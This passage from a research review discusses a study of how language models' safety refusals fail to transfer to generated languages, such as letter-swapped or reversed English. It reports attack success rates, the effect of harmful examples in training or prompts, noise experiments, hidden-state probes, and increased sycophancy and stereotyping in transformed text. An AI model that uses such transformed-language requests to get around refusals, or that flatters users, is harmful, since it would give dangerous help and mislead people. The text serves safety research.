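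The study's abstract reports that GPT-4.1 mini's ASR rose from 13.3% in English to 74.3% in transformed text. Harmful examples, in which a harmful request received a harmful answer, both in transformed text, made up 10% of that model's training data, as they did in the main comparison of models. The next table shows the effect of including these examples in the cases where the researchers also ran the harmless-only version.

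| Model | Harmful share of training data | MMLU, plain | MMLU, transformed | ASR, plain | ASR, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0% | 42.3 | 41.7 | 1.7 | 40.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 10% | 35.0 | 37.0 | 3.7 | 67.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 20% | 39.3 | 37.3 | 5.3 | 79.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 0% | 39.7 | 36.0 | 17.3 | 49.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 10% | 36.7 | 28.0 | 18.7 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 54.7 | 40.0 | 3.7 | 67.0 |
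| Mistral-7B | 10% | 32.3 | 29.0 | 80.3 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10% | 62.7 | 53.0 | 13.3 | 74.3 |

The runs with harmful examples are weak evidence that refusal fails to extend by itself, as is the training on harmful answers by Poppi and colleagues. In Llama3-8B, a 10% share of harmful examples raised the transformed ASR by 27 points. GPT-4.1 mini had no harmless-only run, so it is unclear how much of its 74.3% transformed ASR comes from the language and how much from the harmful examples. The same training also raised its ASR in plain English from zero to 13.3%.

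Not every model kept its ability in transformed text. Qwen2.5-7B solved 75.0% of the GSM8K mathematics problems in English but only 4.7% in transformed text, although it did much better on the other two tests. Mistral-7B gave harmful help with about 80% of requests in both English and transformed text, so its refusal rate had little room to fall.

The gap was smaller in conversations of several turns. On a three-turn test called Red Queen, Llama3-8B trained on harmless text had an ASR of 12.7% in English and 15.3% in transformed text. Li and colleagues count this as the same pattern, but a difference of 2.6 points could easily be due to chance. When 20% of the training examples were harmful, the ASR was 16.7% in English and 27.7% in transformed text.

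### Learning the rule from examples in the prompt

Li and colleagues used in-context learning for commercial models that they did not fine-tune. They placed about 10,000 tokens of transformed questions and answers in the prompt, so that the model could pick up the task from examples without any change to its weights. In the main version, harmful examples again made up 10% of the material. The table compares this with a version that had only harmless examples.

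| Model | ASR, plain English | ASR, transformed, harmless examples only | ASR, transformed, 10% harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–2.3 | 11 | 43.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 12.0 |

Most of Gemini's 43.0% ASR therefore depended on the harmful examples. Without them, its ASR was still higher in transformed text (11%) than in English (1%), while its MMLU score was 83% in transformed text and 89% in English.

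Claude 4 Sonnet, by contrast, gave harmful help more often when all the examples were harmless. Perhaps the harmful examples made the model more likely to refuse, or Anthropic's filters more likely to block the prompt. The harmless-only figures appear to come from a single run of 100 requests, so they are less certain than the others. With only harmless examples, Claude's MMLU score fell from 90% in English to 59% in transformed text. The researchers think this was partly because the model often withheld an answer or asked for clarification.

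These results are hard to reconcile with those of Jiang and colleagues, who also tested Gemini 3 Flash on English requests with the letters replaced. In their test, the model understood every request but gave harmful help with only 1.9% of them. The two studies used different prompts and harmful requests. The long run of examples in the newer study, all answered in transformed text, may have led Gemini to continue in the same way. If so, whether a model refuses harmful requests in a generated language depends on how it learned the language as well as on whether it can read it.

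Among newer models, GPT-5.3 Instant complied with 1% of the transformed harmful requests and refused 70% in ordinary English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned empty answers, which the researchers attribute to filtering by Anthropic. Jiang and colleagues likewise got no usable output from two Claude 4.5 models on requests with replaced letters.

Reversing text instead of replacing letters gave a similar result in Gemini 3 Flash. With harmful examples in the prompt, the model's attack success rate (ASR) was 1.0% in English and 23.3% in reversed text, and its MMLU score fell from 86.3% to 79.7%.

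### What happens when the text is damaged

If a model gives harmful help because it understands the request, making the text harder to read should reduce the attack success rate (ASR). Li and colleagues tested this on Llama3-8B trained with 10% harmful examples by randomly deleting, replacing or inserting characters in the transformed text. The table shows the percentages for MMLU accuracy and ASR in transformed text after deletion and insertion.

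| Noise level | Deletion, MMLU | Deletion, ASR | Insertion, MMLU | Insertion, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.0 | 64.3 | 35.0 | 65.7 |
| 10% | 19.0 | 54.3 | 16.7 | 66.7 |
| 15% | 7.0 | 52.0 | 11.0 | 58.0 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 18.0 | 1.7 | 60.7 |
| 30% | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.7 | 45.0 |
| 40% | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 36.0 |

Accuracy can fall below the 25% expected from guessing because an answer counted as wrong if the model did not write out the question correctly.

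The attack success rate fell almost to zero as deletions made the text unreadable, and replacing characters had the same effect. This supports the view that models gave most of the harmful answers because they understood the text.

Inserted characters were an exception. At 30% noise, the model scored close to zero on all three accuracy tests but still gave harmful help with 45% of requests. Insertion leaves all the original characters in order, so a reader can still get the gist of a sentence. To check whether the harmful answers were real, the researchers read the replies to 100 harmful requests and 100 matched harmless ones. Of the replies to harmful requests, 44% were at least partly relevant, compared with 40% for the harmless requests.

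The model therefore understood much more than its test scores suggested. A model needs every detail to answer an exam question, but it can understand a request for a general guide even if it misses many of the words. A model that scores zero on a test such as MMLU may still understand harmful requests, so studies that infer understanding from such scores may underestimate the risk. Jiang and colleagues used a better check, the understanding rate, which is based on responses to the harmful requests themselves.

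### Agreeing with the user and relying on stereotypes

Safety training usually aims at more than refusal. Li and colleagues also measured reliance on stereotypes and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion even when another answer is better supported. The stereotype questions gave too little information to decide between two people. One asked whether a janitor or a professor had done better in high school, and the correct answer was that nobody could tell. The table gives the percentages of sycophantic and stereotyped answers.

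| Model | Sycophantic, plain | Sycophantic, transformed | Stereotyped, plain | Stereotyped, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 | 68.7 | 2.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56.0 | 70.3 | 7.3 | 28.7 |

Both tendencies grew in transformed text. The researchers conclude that the gap affects trained behaviour in general, not just refusal.

The evidence for this is weaker than for refusal. Both models had seen harmful examples, in the prompt or in training, and there is no version of these tests with only harmless examples. Poorer comprehension could also explain part of the increase. A model that misses a detail may pick one of the two people instead of recognising that the question has no answer, and some of those picks will match the stereotype by chance. The study gives no figures for answers that went against the stereotype, which would show how often this happened.

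### Harm registers later and more weakly

To find out why refusal did not extend to transformed text, the researchers examined the hidden states of Llama3-8B. They trained a simple classifier to separate harmful English requests from their harmless counterparts, then applied it to the same requests in transformed text. In layers 16 to 20, the classifier separated the English requests almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 0.99. For transformed requests, the AUC was about 0.5 in the first eight layers, no better than chance, and about 0.8 in layers 16 to 20.

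The model detected the harm in transformed text, but later and less clearly than in English. Balani and Panda found a similar pattern in Swahili and Telugu, and the result also fits the weak harm signal that Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages.

Li and colleagues then replaced some of the model's internal activity during a transformed request with its activity during the same request in English. In the model trained only on harmless text, this cut the ASR from 52% to 2%. They take this as evidence that the weaker harm signal causes the failures. But the replacement carries over information about the whole English request, not only its harmfulness. It may work for much the same reason as writing out the request in English, so it does not isolate the harm signal as the cause.

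### Is such text too unnatural to matter?

English with its letters exchanged has no native speakers, and almost nobody will use it to ask a chatbot for advice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only rules that work on characters and that their conclusions apply most directly to this controlled setting. The generated text also differs from a real new language in ways that could affect refusal. Bafna and colleagues note that real languages often share words with their relatives, and their method deliberately removes these shared words. Exchanging letters also destroys sound patterns such as vowel harmony in Turkish. Bafna and colleagues recommend using generated languages to supplement research on real low-resource languages, not to replace it.

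The results also conflict with those from natural languages if both are taken as general claims about transfer. Refusal carried over to Basque in the MSafeTemp experiment, and from English alone to eleven other European languages in the RefusEU experiment, but English refusals made almost no difference in the generated language.

One difference is when Llama learned each language. It read Basque and Polish alongside English during pretraining, and may have linked their words and meanings before it learned to refuse. It learned the generated language only after its safety training, from a narrow set of questions and answers. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a released model will behave in Swahili. It is more relevant to a developer who adds a language to a finished model, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did with Hausa and Igbo.

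The artificial setting is an advantage in that case. Hawkins and colleagues used languages that their models already knew, and Upadhayay and Behzadan relied on machine translation. With the generated language, the meaning was exact and the model had almost no previous exposure. The harmless-only run contained nothing that taught the model to comply with harmful requests, yet its ASR still reached 40%. This is good evidence that a model can learn to use a language without its refusals carrying over to it, though the 40% rate may not apply to any real language.

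*Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* ran its word-order experiments on both artificial and natural languages, which is a way to check whether findings from artificial languages apply more widely. Safety researchers could do the same by using only harmless text to teach two copies of a safety-trained model a natural language that it hardly knows. One copy would also be trained on refusals in English, and the other on refusals in the new language. If English refusals again made little difference, the failure would not be specific to languages made by exchanging letters.
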